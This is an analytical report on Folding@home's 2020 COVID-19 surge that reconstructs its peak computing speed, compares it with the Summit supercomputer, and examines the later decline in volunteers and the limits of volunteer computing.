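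The shortage left many of the machines in the headline figures without work for much of the day. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article had kept three computers on for several days and received about eight hours of work.

The shortage lasted into April. A volunteer in *Over 2 exaflops!* noted that the servers never sent out more than about 130,000 work units an hour, which he thought was too few even for 1.5 exaFLOPS. He estimated that the project needed at least 400,000 an hour.

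How many machines 130,000 units an hour could keep busy depends on how long each unit took. If the average was two hours, they could occupy 260,000 processors, counting each GPU as one, and if it was four hours, 520,000. Zimmerman and colleagues say that a unit took anywhere from tens of minutes to a few days, but they give no average, so the size of the shortage is unclear. The volunteer's estimate may also be too high because it assumes that every machine in the 50-day count was still waiting for work, when many had probably left.

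The project lost far more computing power when a GPU sat idle than when a CPU did. In *FAH Stats*, a volunteer who logged the server data for a week found that the project was assigning CPU and GPU units at about the same rate. But a unit on one of his GPUs earned about 85 times as many points as a unit on his 24-core processor. Points reflect more than the number of operations, so the real gap in computing was probably different.

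### Reconstructing the peak

Folding@home can't measure its speed directly because volunteers turn their machines on and off, the hardware varies, and the client contacts the servers only at the start and end of a work unit. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore counted the devices that had participated within a three-day window and multiplied each count by an assumed speed. They used 0.0127 teraFLOPS per CPU core and 3.53 x86-equivalent teraFLOPS (1.672 native) per GPU.

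For the x86-equivalent peak, the calculation is:

- 280,000 GPUs × 3.53 teraFLOPS = 988,400 teraFLOPS
- 4.8 million cores × 0.0127 teraFLOPS = 60,960 teraFLOPS

The total is about 1.05 exaFLOPS, close to the published 1.01. The difference could come from rounding in the number of GPUs. GPUs account for 94% of the total, so the millions of CPU cores in the headlines added little to it.

At the native speed of 1.672 teraFLOPS per GPU, the same GPUs supply 468,160 teraFLOPS, and the total falls to about 0.53 exaFLOPS. By this measure the project never reached an exaFLOPS within a three-day window, so its claim to be the first exascale computer depends on the x86-equivalent figure.

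The same method also reproduces the website's figures to within 3%. For March 25, 435,563 GPUs and 4,630,510 cores give 1.60 x86-equivalent exaFLOPS, against 1.555 on the page, and 0.79 native exaFLOPS, against 0.768. The close match suggests that the website multiplied the number of devices of each type by a roughly fixed speed, although a site administrator had said on the forum that the speed was calculated from returned work units. If the speeds were fixed, a GPU that returned one unit in February and none afterward still added its full speed to the total in late March.

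The website's two speeds also give an estimate of a missing GPU count. Each CPU core adds the same amount to both speeds, so the difference comes entirely from GPUs, at 1.858 teraFLOPS each. On April 8 the difference was 1.18 exaFLOPS, which implies about 635,000 GPUs. For March 25 this method gives 423,000, about 3% too low. NSF's figure of more than 600,000 GPUs is consistent with the April 8 estimate, so it probably came from the 50-day count too.

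By that estimate, the 50-day count included more than twice as many GPUs as the three-day peak of 280,000. The 50-day window on April 8 went back to February 18, before the surge began, so it included every machine that had joined during the surge and returned at least one unit, even if it had since stopped running.

The three-day count is much better, but it has a similar flaw on a smaller scale. A machine that ran for one evening counts as much as one that ran day and night, because the method doesn't subtract hours when a computer was off or waiting for work.

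The assumed speeds have the opposite bias. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that a GTX 980, a graphics card from 2014, can reach 5 native teraFLOPS, three times the speed they assumed for the average GPU. A processor core from 2013 can reach 0.046 teraFLOPS, more than three times their assumption. If all 280,000 GPUs had been as fast as a GTX 980, they alone would have supplied 1.4 native exaFLOPS.

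However, 5 teraFLOPS is roughly the GTX 980's theoretical speed, which no card sustains all day. Suppose that a GTX 980 reached half that speed while working and was available 68% of the time, the figure that Anderson and Fedak's data give for SETI@home in 2006. It would average 1.7 teraFLOPS, almost exactly what the project assumed. The project's low assumed speed per GPU may therefore roughly offset the fact that it didn't deduct idle time. Newer cards would raise the true speed, and the shortage of work units would lower it. About half a native exaFLOPS is a reasonable estimate of the peak, but it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

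### What the comparison with Summit means

Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the world's fastest supercomputer in early 2020. Press reports described Folding@home as more than twice as fast as Summit and then, within about a month, as about 15 times as fast. Part of the increase was real growth, but the reports also compared different things.

| Folding@home's speed | Summit's speed | Ratio |
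| --- | --- | --- |
| 470 petaFLOPS, native, 50-day count | 200 petaFLOPS, theoretical peak | 2.4 |
| 1,555 petaFLOPS, x86-equivalent, 50-day count | 148.6 petaFLOPS, measured | 10.5 |
| 2,400 petaFLOPS, x86-equivalent, 50-day count | 149 petaFLOPS, measured | 16 |
| 1,010 petaFLOPS, x86-equivalent, 3-day count | 200 petaFLOPS, theoretical peak | 5 |
| 530 petaFLOPS, native, 3-day count | 200 petaFLOPS, theoretical peak | 2.7 |

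Tom's Hardware's *Folding@Home Now More Powerful Than Top 500 Supercomputers Combined* is one source of the 15-times claim. Zimmerman and colleagues published the ratio of 5. The last row is a fairer comparison because it uses native figures and because Summit, like Folding@home, gets most of its speed from GPUs.

Numerical precision complicates even that comparison. Summit's measured speed comes from HPL, a benchmark that solves equations with 64-bit numbers. The GPUs in home computers are built mainly for 32-bit numbers and are much slower at 64-bit work. According to Merritt, Summit had already reached 3.3 exaFLOPS on AI tasks that mix in less precise numbers. Whether Folding@home was the first exascale computer therefore also depends on the type of arithmetic.

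The more important difference is that Summit's 27,648 GPUs exchange data over a very fast internal network, so thousands of them can share one calculation. Folding@home's machines can't exchange data while they work. The project acknowledged this in a tweet on April 13, describing Summit as running short calculations on thousands of GPUs at once, while Folding@home spread longer calculations around the world in smaller chunks.

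This was often sufficient for the coronavirus research, because each simulated system, at most about 453,000 atoms, fit on one volunteer's machine, and the researchers needed many separate runs to see rare movements. The project generated 0.1 seconds of simulated protein motion in total, whereas a typical data set covers a few microseconds. That total combines many short simulations of dozens of different systems. Folding@home couldn't have produced a continuous 0.1-second simulation of one protein.

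Volunteers did supply an enormous amount of arithmetic for work that splits into independent pieces. Sixteen supercomputers that the US government, companies and universities pooled for COVID-19 research had a combined speed of 330 petaFLOPS, less than Folding@home's native peak. But 280,000 GPUs on home internet connections would have been little use for a weather forecast, in which every region depends on its neighbors at each step.

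## How quickly did the surge fade, and why do volunteers leave?

By November 2021, a year and a half after its peak, Folding@home had probably lost about nine-tenths of its pandemic volunteers. By August 2025 it had about 6,500 active users, down from 30,000 before the pandemic. Its published speed on October 31, 2025, was 12.9 native petaFLOPS, about 2.4% of the peak. The best-supported explanation for the decline is that few new people joined once public attention faded, so the project couldn't replace those who left. Volunteers often blame electricity bills.

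### Folding@home's numbers after April 2020

Folding@home's statistics page lists only current totals. A volunteer who tests the software said in *Historical TFLOPS stats*, a forum thread from March 2025, that the project keeps no history. The Internet Archive has copies of the page from 2018 onward, but a change of method in 2020 makes them hard to compare.

Folding@home's *Updating our CPU and GPU counts* announced that change. Later in 2020, staff noticed that the number of GPUs was rising much faster than the number of simulations coming in. They suspected that the extra devices came from containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. If a container doesn't save its files, it gets a new ID every time it starts, and the server counts it as a new device. The longer the activity window, the more often the same machine appears in the total. As a quick fix, the project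 shortened the window, and it planned to measure performance by the amount of simulation data instead.

Shortening the window could sharply lower the published speed even if no volunteers left, because the 50-day total in April 2020 was more than twice the three-day peak. The 50-day window also hid the start of the real decline, since a machine that returned its last work unit on April 19 stayed in the total until June 8.

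The official page counts computers. To estimate the number of people, a volunteer in *Seek help about data of participants* (2022) recommended Extreme Overclocking, an independent site that tracks usernames. The site treats a username as active if it has completed at least one work unit in the past week. Around November 1, 2021, the site listed 27,300 active usernames out of 900,039, according to *How many points have been awarded in total?*.

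That count misses active people in smaller teams, because the site follows only the top 12,000. It can also count one person more than once, because a person can have several usernames. A volunteer in the same thread used many, and he recalled that during the 2020 surge some virtual machines had each appeared under a new name.

In March 2025, another volunteer said that the number of active users had mostly stayed between 8,000 and 12,000 since the end of the pandemic downturn. That August, vica153 (2025) asked in *How many people are really contributing to F@H?* how many donors were still doing useful amounts of work, and a moderator estimated that there were about 6,500 active users.

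| Date | Active users | GPUs | CPU cores | x86-equivalent petaFLOPS | Activity window |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2020 | About 30,000 | – | 327,712 | 99 | Probably 50 days for cores and speed |
| Spring 2020, peak | About 340,000 (estimate) | 280,000 | 4.8 million | 1,010 | 3 days |
| April 17, 2020 | – | – | – | 2,600 | 50 days |
| November 2021 | 27,300 | – | – | – | 1 week |
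| March 2025 | 8,000–12,000 | – | – | – | 1 week |
| August 2025 | About 6,500 | – | – | – | 1 week |
| October 31, 2025 | – | About 6,400 (estimate) | About 170,000 (estimate) | 24.8 | Shorter than 50 days |

The estimate of 340,000 people at the peak is based on the 4.8 million cores, which represent about 616,000 computers at the March 25 statistics page's average of nearly eight cores per processor. It assumes 1.8 computers per person, the ratio Anderson and Fedak found at SETI@home. The true number may be lower, because some computers were counted more than once.

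The device estimates for October 2025 use the fixed speeds that reproduced the website's 2020 totals. The native and x86-equivalent speeds differed by 11.9 petaFLOPS, which implies about 6,400 GPUs at a difference of 1.858 teraFLOPS per GPU. Those GPUs account for 10.7 of the 12.9 native petaFLOPS, and it would take about 170,000 processor cores to supply the remaining 2.2.

These estimates hold only if the website still assigns the same speed to every device of a given type. It did so in the past, according to a volunteer in *Number of active folders going down?*. If half the Windows computers left, the reported total speed for Windows fell by half, and an old budget graphics card counted the same as a new high-end one. If the project has since switched to measuring simulation data, as it planned, the device estimates are unreliable, but the reported speed is a better measure of the work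 done.

### How long the fall took

The table has no speeds between April 2020 and October 2025, so the time Folding@home took to fall to half or a tenth of its peak has to be estimated. The three ways to do this all assume that the project lost a constant fraction of its machines or people each month.

| Basis of the estimate | Time to half the peak | Time to a tenth of the peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
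| Average stay of 91 days and no new recruits | 2 months | 7 months |
| Active usernames in November 2021 | 5 months | 17 months |
| Published speed in October 2025 | 12 months | 41 months |

The first estimate uses the average stay of SETI@home's hosts in 2006. If departures are random and nobody new joins, half the machines are gone after 63 days and nine-tenths after 210. Some people kept joining Folding@home, which would have slowed the fall. But people who joined in a crisis may have left sooner than SETI@home's volunteers did.

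The second compares the 27,300 usernames with the estimated 340,000 people at the peak, a fall of 92% in about 18 months. If repeated counting had inflated the peak by 50%, the real fall would still be 88%.

The third estimate is almost certainly too slow because it spreads the decline evenly over five and a half years, although most of the pandemic volunteers had left by November 2021.

Folding@home therefore probably fell to half its peak sometime between mid-June and mid-September 2020, and to a tenth sometime between November 2020 and the autumn of 2021. The decline was uneven. When the project announced its change of method, it said the number of simulations coming in had recently grown, so some of the growth in devices later that year was real.

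By late 2025, Folding@home was smaller than before the pandemic. Its x86-equivalent speed was a quarter of the 99 petaFLOPS listed before the surge, though the earlier figure probably used the 50-day window. In a stable population with an average stay of 91 days, that window gives a total about 50% higher than a three-day window would, and correcting for this raises the ratio to about 38%. The 6,500 active users were 22% of the earlier 30,000, though Folding@home describes the 30,000 as devices, while Voelz and colleagues describe them as active users.

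### How faster GPUs hide the loss of volunteers

Team AnandTech, a group of Folding@home volunteers from a computer hardware forum, peaked at 1,481 active members on April 19, 2020. By January 2024 it had 83, a fall of 94%. Yet it earned about 26.9 billion points that month, more than in any other, according to *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026*. It earned 8 billion in the December 2020 event.

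The 83 members averaged about 10 million points each per day. Vica153's graphics card, an RTX 4060, earned about 3.3 million a day, so the average member matched the output of about three such cards running nonstop. Vica153's previous card, an RX 5700 XT, had earned only 1.3 million a day.

Points exaggerate the growth in computing power because they include bonuses, which can be worth several times the base award. Even so, the team's output probably held up far better than its membership.

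The same may be true of Folding@home as a whole. If the website still counts every GPU as 1.672 native teraFLOPS, replacing an old card with a new one adds nothing to the published speed. If the 6,400 GPUs of October 2025 actually averaged 5 teraFLOPS each, they and the processors would supply about 34 petaFLOPS, or 6% of the peak instead of 2.4%. Measuring the work returned would then understate the loss of volunteers, but the faster cards wouldn't have come close to making up for that loss.

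### What caused the decline

The growth of Folding@home's contributor list suggests that public attention faded quickly. The list gained about 900,000 names between mid-March and mid-April 2020, reaching 2.6 million. By November 2021 it had about 2.9 million entries, a gain of at most about 300,000 in 18 months. That is roughly 16,000 a month, less than one-fiftieth of the rate during the surge. The number of new people may be even lower, because the later list has a separate entry for each team a person has contributed to.

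Volunteer projects always lose people, so they shrink when recruitment collapses, even if the remaining members stay just as committed. SETI@home had the same problem when its launch publicity ended. By late 2020, COVID-19 volunteers also had less reason to feel their help was urgent. After Pfizer announced that its vaccine was 90% effective, one volunteer asked whether it was all right to stop, because the machines had kept the office hot all year.

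Rosetta@home, a BOINC project that also studied the coronavirus, runs its calculations on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. Its speed reached 1.7 petaFLOPS on March 28, 2020, then fell 71% to 0.49 by September 19. At a constant rate, it would have halved about every three months. That is about the rate of decline estimated for Folding@home, even though Rosetta@home's volunteers weren't giving up GPU time they could have used for something else.

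Rosetta@home kept shrinking after 2020. It had about 55,000 active computers in September of that year, but a later, undated count lists 23,122. Active users fell by 70%, from 39,520 in an earlier count on the project's server page to 11,730 in the later one, although about 15,000 more people had registered. This is another sign that recruitment had dried up.

The later count also gives Rosetta@home's total speed as only 0.069 petaFLOPS. The speed per active computer had fallen by two-thirds since September 2020, from about 8.9 to 3 gigaFLOPS. Volunteers are unlikely to have switched to slower computers, so their machines were probably spending less time on the project, possibly because it had less work to send them.

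Folding@home's shortage of work units may have driven some people away in spring 2020. Someone who installed the program to help in an emergency and received no work could reasonably conclude that the project didn't need another computer. But nobody seems to have surveyed the people who quit, and the shortage can't explain why the decline continued for years after the project had expanded its servers. The shortage would also have lowered the three-day count, because a machine that waited more than three days for work wasn't counted, even if its owner still wanted to help.

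There is little evidence about the return to workplaces. *Volunteer contributions to Wikipedia increased during COVID-19 mobility restrictions* (2021) found that people edited Wikipedia more after restrictions on movement took effect. Edits to the English edition up to October 2020 were about 7.9% higher than a year earlier, compared with an increase of 4.2% over the previous four years combined. The study also found an influx of new editors, especially on the larger editions.

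However, unlike editing an encyclopedia, running Folding@home takes very little attention after the first few minutes, so a volunteer who goes back to the office can leave a home computer running. Restrictions may have affected recruitment more than retention, since people stuck at home had time to read about the project and install the software.

The return to workplaces would have affected institutions' machines more directly. Rutgers University lent Folding@home its student computer labs and a supercomputer, becoming one of the project's top 100 donors, but students would eventually have needed the labs again. Companies running the software on spare servers could also withdraw them at any time. The use of disposable virtual machines in 2020 suggests that some of the later growth came from rented or corporate computers, but their share is unknown.

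Institutions can't account for most of the decline, though. Data centers probably supplied less than 11% of Folding@home's native speed in late March 2020. That figure excludes office and lab computers running Windows. But even if institutions of all kinds had supplied a third of the peak computing power and all had left, two-thirds would have remained. The published speed fell by about 98%, so most individual volunteers must have left too.

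Volunteers mention electricity more than any other reason for leaving. The tester in *Historical TFLOPS stats* said that people were enthusiastic for the first month of the pandemic and left when their power bills arrived. In *Folding@Home's Exascale Compute Power Helped Unravel Covid's Secrets*, a thread on the Tom's Hardware forum, one volunteer described running a graphics card day and night from February 2020 and buying a second to contribute more. They quit in January 2021 because of the bills and sold the second card. Another person who stopped that month had been paying an extra $250 a month.

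Most volunteers would have paid much less. Vica153's card draws 95 watts, so running it continuously for a month uses about 68 kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $10, not counting the rest of the computer. A $250 bill would require about 2.3 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 24 such cards draw. Electricity costs therefore fall mainly on the enthusiasts with the most hardware, and these costs may explain a larger share of the lost computing power than of the lost volunteers.

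Heat is another burden on volunteers. A moderator in *Overall F@H Stats Graph?* had heard that participation picks up in winter and drops a little in summer. One Folding@home volunteer's forum signature lists a graphics card plus "occasional CPU folding in the cold". The August 2025 count of 6,500 users may therefore be slightly below that year's average, but a seasonal dip can't explain a decline that lasted through several winters.

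Cryptocurrency mining competes for the same graphics cards and pays their owners. The volunteer who sold a card in January 2021 complained that many people were using theirs for mining. In *Milkyway@Home*, an older discussion of a different decline, a member of the Overclockers UK forum blamed their team's loss of activity on mining, electricity costs and Folding@home's withdrawal of Bigadv work units. Another member added that a growing choice of projects had spread volunteers too thinly. These are opinions about one group of hobbyists, and neither discussion includes data on how many people switched to mining. Mining also can't explain why Rosetta@home declined about as fast.

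### The end of the PlayStation 3 client

Folding@home had lost a large group of machines once before. Its PlayStation 3 client stopped running on November 6, 2012, which removed every console still taking part, even if its owner wanted to continue.

A volunteer in the forum thread *2012 slump?* said the number of contributors had plummeted that year and wondered whether people were replacing their PCs with tablets and phones. It's unclear how much of the drop came after the consoles stopped contributing, so the end of the console client may not be the main cause.

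The project's speed still rose, from more than 6 native petaFLOPS in November 2011, a year before the consoles left, to more than 7 by mid-May 2013. Its x86-equivalent speed nearly doubled over the same period, from almost 8 petaFLOPS to 14.87. Part of this increase may be artificial, because on February 26, 2013, the project adjusted how it calculated speed. Later growth is easier to trust, and native speed reached 9 petaFLOPS by September 9.

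GPUs could replace the consoles' computing power because each console supplied only a fixed amount, and its hardware was aging. After 2020, Folding@home lost GPUs too.

### Who volunteers, and why

Anderson reports that surveys have found most people who lend their computers are middle-aged men who work in information technology. Research on Folding@home also found that many participants were men and many worked with computers.

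More than 400 active Folding@home participants answered a survey in which they said they wanted to contribute to research. Many had friends or relatives with one of the diseases the project studies. Voelz and colleagues describe similar motives, along with scientific curiosity, and add that gamers and computing enthusiasts enjoy the technical challenge and the points.

SETI@home did not research disease, but its volunteers also put science first. According to *Scientists@Home*, Holohan and Garg found that the volunteers' most important motives were helping research, reputation and gaining technical knowledge. Belonging to a team and keeping up social ties were secondary.

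To learn why people quit, researchers would have to contact former volunteers or follow new ones from the day they joined, because the motives of active volunteers can't explain why others left. The surveys do suggest why a pandemic would attract people who soon leave. In spring 2020 nearly everyone had a personal connection to the disease, including people with no interest in computers, and for many of them that connection weakened as the emergency passed. Someone whose parent has Alzheimer's disease has a more lasting reason to take part. In *2021 in review, and happy new year 2022*, Folding@home said it would shift some of its effort back to Alzheimer's and other long-standing problems.

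Projects have tried to keep volunteers by making participation competitive and sociable. SETI@home let people form teams, usually based on country, institution or type of computer, and ranked both teams and individuals. Some members recruited friends and relatives to improve their team's position, according to *SETI@home*. Experienced volunteers answered newcomers' questions on message boards and gave one-on-one technical help over Skype.

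These efforts didn't stop SETI@home's long decline, though it might have been faster without them. They seem to work better at increasing what committed volunteers contribute than at keeping casual ones. A ranking gives someone near the top a reason to buy another graphics card, but it offers little to a person with one laptop who can't catch up.

Payment might appeal to a wider group. Anderson suggested that volunteers could be paid in a cryptocurrency that uses BOINC calculations as its proof of work, the computing that a participant must do to earn new tokens. One such system already existed by then, but BOINC has continued to lose volunteers since. Nobody has shown whether tokens slowed the loss, and they would give volunteers a financial reason to take part only if they were worth more than the electricity used to earn them.

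### The small group that stays

Very few of the people who joined Folding@home in spring 2020 stayed. The contributor list gained 900,000 names during the surge, but only 27,300 usernames were active in November 2021. Even if all the active users had joined during the surge, only 3% of the newcomers would still have been taking part. The real share was probably lower, because some active users had joined before the pandemic, although small teams missing from the count could raise it somewhat.

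Team AnandTech's figures give a similar limit. Its 83 members in January 2024 equaled 5.6% of the number active on its best day in 2020, and some of them had probably started volunteering before the surge.

The volunteer vica153 estimated from the August 2025 rankings that about 350 people did around 90% of Folding@home's work and another 3,500 or so did the rest. The estimate relies on points, which favor people with fast hardware and undervalue anyone who runs the software without a passkey, the code that qualifies a volunteer for bonus points. Another volunteer had noticed users with apparently high-end equipment who earned only the base points.

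Folding@home's managers likewise say that hardware enthusiasts supply a disproportionate share of its computing power. This makes the project less vulnerable to losing casual volunteers, but a few hundred people's decisions could determine most of its output. If vica153's estimate is right, losing half of the top 350 would cut Folding@home's output by about 45%, assuming that they contribute equally, while losing all 3,500 others would cut it by only 10%.

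## What fraction of the world's idle computing power was mobilized?

In 2018, volunteer computing used about 0.035% of the world's personal computers and delivered about 0.0016% of their theoretical computing power. At its 2020 peak, Folding@home used a similar share of PCs and between 0.03% and 0.3% of suitable GPUs. One well-known estimate of volunteer computing's potential is thousands of times higher than the computing power projects have received. It assumes that 5% to 10% of people who hear about volunteer computing will take part, a figure that traces back to a poll that asked college students what they might do.

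### The calculation

The computing power that projects receive is the product of seven numbers:

- the number of machines in existence
- the share whose owners hear of a project
- the share of those owners who join
- the share of joiners still enrolled
- the share of time that an enrolled machine is available
- the share of work not lost to duplication or error
- the speed of each machine

The mobilized fraction is the result divided by the theoretical power of all the machines. It shrinks quickly because the shares multiply. If 10% of owners hear of a project, 10% of those join, and 10% of the joiners are still enrolled, only 0.1% of machines are taking part.

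It's hard to measure how many PC owners hear of a project, but dividing the number of active machines by the number of PCs gives the share whose owners heard of it, joined and stayed.

In 2006, Anderson and Fedak estimated that about 1 million of the world's roughly 1 billion PCs, or 0.1%, were taking part in BOINC projects, Folding@home, GIMPS and a few others. They thought the share could grow 10- to 100-fold as projects spread into more fields and marketed themselves better, but it fell. The table adds figures from Anderson's 2011 slides, *The Limits of Volunteer Computing*, and his 2018 paper on BOINC. The last row compares Folding@home's peak with the 2018 totals for all PCs.

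| Date | PCs in the world | Computers taking part | Share of PCs | Theoretical power of all PCs | Power delivered | Share of power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 1 billion | 1 million | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 1.5 billion | 800,000 | 0.053% | 1,000 exaFLOPS | 14 petaFLOPS | 0.0014% |
| 2018 | 2 billion | 700,000 | 0.035% | 6,000 exaFLOPS | 93 petaFLOPS | 0.0016% |
| 2020, Folding@home only | 2 billion | 616,000 (estimate) | 0.031% | 6,000 exaFLOPS | 530 petaFLOPS, native (estimate) | 0.009% |

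Between 2011 and 2018, the share of PCs taking part fell by a third, while the share of computing power barely changed. But the 2018 figure of 93 petaFLOPS may include Folding@home. Using the 22.6 petaFLOPS reported for BOINC alone would lower that year's share of computing power to 0.0004%.

Counting people gives a smaller share than counting computers. Lavoie and Hendren compared BOINC's 175,000 active volunteers with an estimated 4 billion internet users, a share of about 0.004%. Their count of 858,000 computers is about 0.043% of 2 billion PCs. The share of computers is about ten times higher because the average volunteer had almost five computers and the world had about twice as many internet users as PCs.

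### Anderson's estimate of the potential

Anderson's 2018 estimate starts with 2 billion consumer desktops and laptops. At 3 teraFLOPS each, their combined theoretical speed is 6,000 exaFLOPS. If 5% to 10% of owners took part and their machines were available 60% of the time, projects would have 180 to 360 exaFLOPS. That is about 2,000 to 4,000 times the 93 petaFLOPS they received.

The gap exists because fewer PCs took part than the estimate assumes, and those that did delivered less on average. If 5% to 10% of PCs had taken part, there would have been 100 to 200 million of them, which is 140 to 290 times the real number. At 60% availability, a 3-teraFLOPS PC would average 1.8 teraFLOPS, but the average device delivered 0.13, about 14 times less.

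The assumed speed of three teraFLOPS is probably too high. That was the theoretical speed of a new PC in 2018, including its GPU, and many of the 2 billion PCs were older laptops with much slower graphics chips. The number of PCs is also rough, since Anderson took it from a 2014 page on Reference.com.

The estimate is also best read as an upper limit because it omits three of the listed factors. Anderson says that 5% to 10% of people *who learn about* volunteer computing participate, so applying that rate to every PC assumes that every owner has heard of it. The estimate also leaves out work lost to duplication and people who join but later quit.

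Phones could in theory raise the limit. Anderson counted about 10 billion mobile devices, with GPUs of up to 4 teraFLOPS, and expected their total capacity to match that of PCs soon. But in 2018 no BOINC project had an application that used a phone's GPU. Apple's rules kept BOINC off iPhones, and on Android it ran only when the phone was plugged in and fully charged. Android devices did 0.4% of SETI@home's computing, so it makes sense to leave phones out of the calculation for now.

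### Would 5% to 10% of people really join?

For this figure, Anderson cites David Toth's *Increasing Participation in Volunteer Computing* (2011), a study of why people don't take part. It found that the way a project was described did not affect how likely people were to join.

*A brief history of BOINC* (Anderson, 2022) describes a study by Toth, a professor at Merrimack College, who divided students there into three groups and gave each a different description of BOINC. One description emphasized science, another credit and competition, and the third community. Roughly 5% of the students said they would definitely run BOINC, and another 10% to 15% said they might try it.

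The poll therefore measured only intention. The lower figure of 5% matches the share of students who were certain. If 10% of students said they "might", about half of them would have to follow through to reach the upper figure of 10%. Students could say yes in the poll without doing anything more, whereas a real volunteer has to install the program and put up with the heat, the fan noise and a higher electricity bill.

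Students at one college are also an unusual sample. Most volunteers are middle-aged men who work in information technology, so the rate among the general public could be quite different.

SETI@home's move to BOINC shows that a small amount of effort can deter many volunteers, even those who have already joined a project and stayed. Anderson recalls that the number of volunteers fell from about 600,000 to about 300,000 when they had to switch to the new program. Part of the reason was a backlash against BOINC's complexity.

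Folding@home's surge is another test of the 5% to 10% figure. By June 2020, the project had counted over 4 million devices in total, equal to about 0.2% of the world's PCs. If 5% to 10% of the owners who heard about the project had joined, only 2% to 4% of owners could have heard about it, which seems low given how much press coverage it got during the pandemic. If a fifth of owners had heard about it, which is only a guess, about 1% of those who had heard joined. The true rate would be lower, because the total counts some machines more than once.

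The surge also suggests that Toth's result about descriptions doesn't apply to every kind of appeal. His students read three accounts of the same software, none of which offered a new reason to join. Folding@home's appeal for help against COVID-19 did offer one, and its contributor list gained 900,000 names within about a month.

### Would more publicity be enough?

Anderson thinks publicity is the bottleneck. In his history of BOINC, he writes that volunteer computing "converts publicity to FLOPs" and that projects need repeated media coverage, ideally every year or so. If he is right, the main problem is that too few computer owners hear of a project, and a large company's marketing should help.

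Several companies tried:

- Intel's Progress Thru Processors ran through Facebook. People could sign up, download BOINC and follow their statistics without leaving the site, but Anderson says it never gained traction.
- HTC planned to offer BOINC during the setup of its new flagship phone, under the name Power to Give. A month before the launch, Samsung released a better and cheaper phone. HTC's sales collapsed and the company lost interest.
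- Samsung had its own version, called Power Sleep.
- Sony installed BOINC on its laptops and asked buyers during setup whether they wanted to take part. This brought IBM's World Community Grid, a BOINC project that hosts research in several fields, about 40,000 computers for a while.

The Intel, HTC and Samsung campaigns led to no lasting increase, which counts against the idea that many people would join if they knew about volunteer computing. But this is weak evidence, because Anderson doesn't say how many people saw each campaign, and HTC's failed partly for commercial reasons.

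Sony's arrangement comes closest to directly measuring the share of people who join, because every buyer who went through setup saw the offer and could accept it with almost no effort. If 5% to 10% accepted, 40,000 participating computers would correspond to 400,000 to 800,000 laptops. If Sony shipped BOINC on more than 800,000 laptops, the rate was below 5%. Anderson gives no shipment figure, so the actual rate is unknown.

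Even a campaign that recruited well might not have produced a lasting increase, because most recruits soon leave.

### How long machines stay enrolled

Heien, Kondo and Anderson (2010) provide the best data on this in *Correlated Resource Models of Internet End Hosts*. They analyzed 2.7 million computers that took part in SETI@home between January 2006 and September 2010, and measured each machine's lifetime as the time between its first and last contact with the server. They left out machines with contacts after July 1, 2010, to avoid a bias toward short stays.

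The lifetimes fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for how long things last. The share of machines still enrolled after *t* days is exp(−(*t*/135)^0.58), assuming the paper's parameter of 135 is in days. Because the exponent is below 1, machines become less likely to leave the longer they stay.

| Time since joining | Share still enrolled |
| --- | --- |
| 1 week | 84% |
| 30 days | 66% |
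| 72 days | 50% |
| 1 year | 17% |
| 2 years | 7% |

About a third of machines leave in the first 30 days. Of those that last a year, only about 8% leave in the next 30 days.

The average stay under this curve is about 213 days, more than twice the 91 days that Anderson and Fedak found. Their average left out machines still running, and they couldn't have observed many long stays because BOINC had been in public use for only about two years by early 2006.

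The number of active machines supports the longer average. SETI@home had 300,000 to 350,000 machines active at any one time, and 2.7 million joined over 56 months, or about 1,600 a day. Dividing the number active by the number joining each day gives an average stay of 190 to 220 days.

The curve also comes close to Folding@home's decline. It predicts that about 10% of a group of new machines will remain after 18 months. In November 2021, roughly 18 months after its peak, Folding@home had about 8% of its estimated peak number of people. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for machines and the second is for people, some of whom joined after the peak. Still, the pandemic volunteers may not have been much less loyal than SETI@home's, though far more of them arrived at once.

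The most useful figure for estimating the mobilized fraction is the share of participating machines that are active at a given time. For SETI@home, this was 11% to 13% of the machines that took part over a 56-month period.

### How much of each machine a project gets

Estimates of availability agree fairly well. In 2006, SETI@home's machines were free to compute about 68% of the time. Anderson's 2011 slides give an average of 65%, and his 2018 paper uses 60% for PCs and 40% for mobile devices.

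These figures describe volunteers' machines, which are probably available more of the time than other people's. Someone who already leaves a computer on all day is a natural candidate to volunteer, and some volunteers leave theirs on just to run the project's software. If a campaign brought in millions of ordinary laptop owners, average availability would probably fall.

An average also doesn't show how long computers stay free at a time. In *Discovering Statistical Models of Availability in Large Distributed Systems*, Javadi, Kondo and colleagues recorded when the processors of about 230,000 SETI@home machines were free, from April 2007 to January 2009. Their data cover 57,800 years of processor time and 102 million free periods, so the average period lasted at most about five hours.

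Most periods were much shorter. Among the 21% of machines whose availability followed no pattern, the longest 20% of periods contained about 90% of the available time. Only about 6% of all machines followed a regular daily cycle.

These interruptions do little harm to independent work units, because BOINC can save its progress and restart later.

Projects also lose part of the computing that machines do while available. Anderson and Fedak calculated that SETI@home could use 28% of its hardware's speed in 2006, after accounting for idle time, competing programs and duplicated work. Their paper's conclusion gives a sustained rate of 95.5 teraFLOPS, which is only 18% of the hardware's speed, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 28% may be too high because the calculation multiplies the factors as if they were independent. It would overstate the total if, for example, faster machines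 were usually on less often. The benchmark may also have run faster than SETI@home's real calculations. The lower figure is probably closer to what the project received, because *SETI@home* gives about 100 teraFLOPS for 2006.

Duplication was the largest single loss and the easiest to reduce. Once SETI@home stopped routinely checking reliable machines, the loss fell from half to a few percent. With that change, the 2006 machines could have delivered nearly twice as much useful computing.

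### A lower estimate of the potential

The table lists the shares in the calculation. Nobody has measured the share of owners who hear about volunteer computing, so it has to be inferred from the number of computers taking part in 2018. If 12% of joiners were still enrolled and 5% to 10% of those who heard about it had joined, 3% to 6% of owners must have heard about it.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis | How firm |
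| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCs in existence | 2 billion | Anderson, from a 2014 web page | Rough |
| Owners who hear about it | 3% to 6% | Worked out from the other factors | Very weak |
| Those who join | 5% to 10% | Toth's poll of students | Weak, and probably too high |
| Joiners still enrolled | 12% | Heien and colleagues | Good for SETI@home over about five years |
| Availability | 60% to 68% | Measurements by the BOINC client | Good for volunteers, probably too high for others |
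| Work not lost to duplication | 50%, later over 90% | *SETI@home* | Good |

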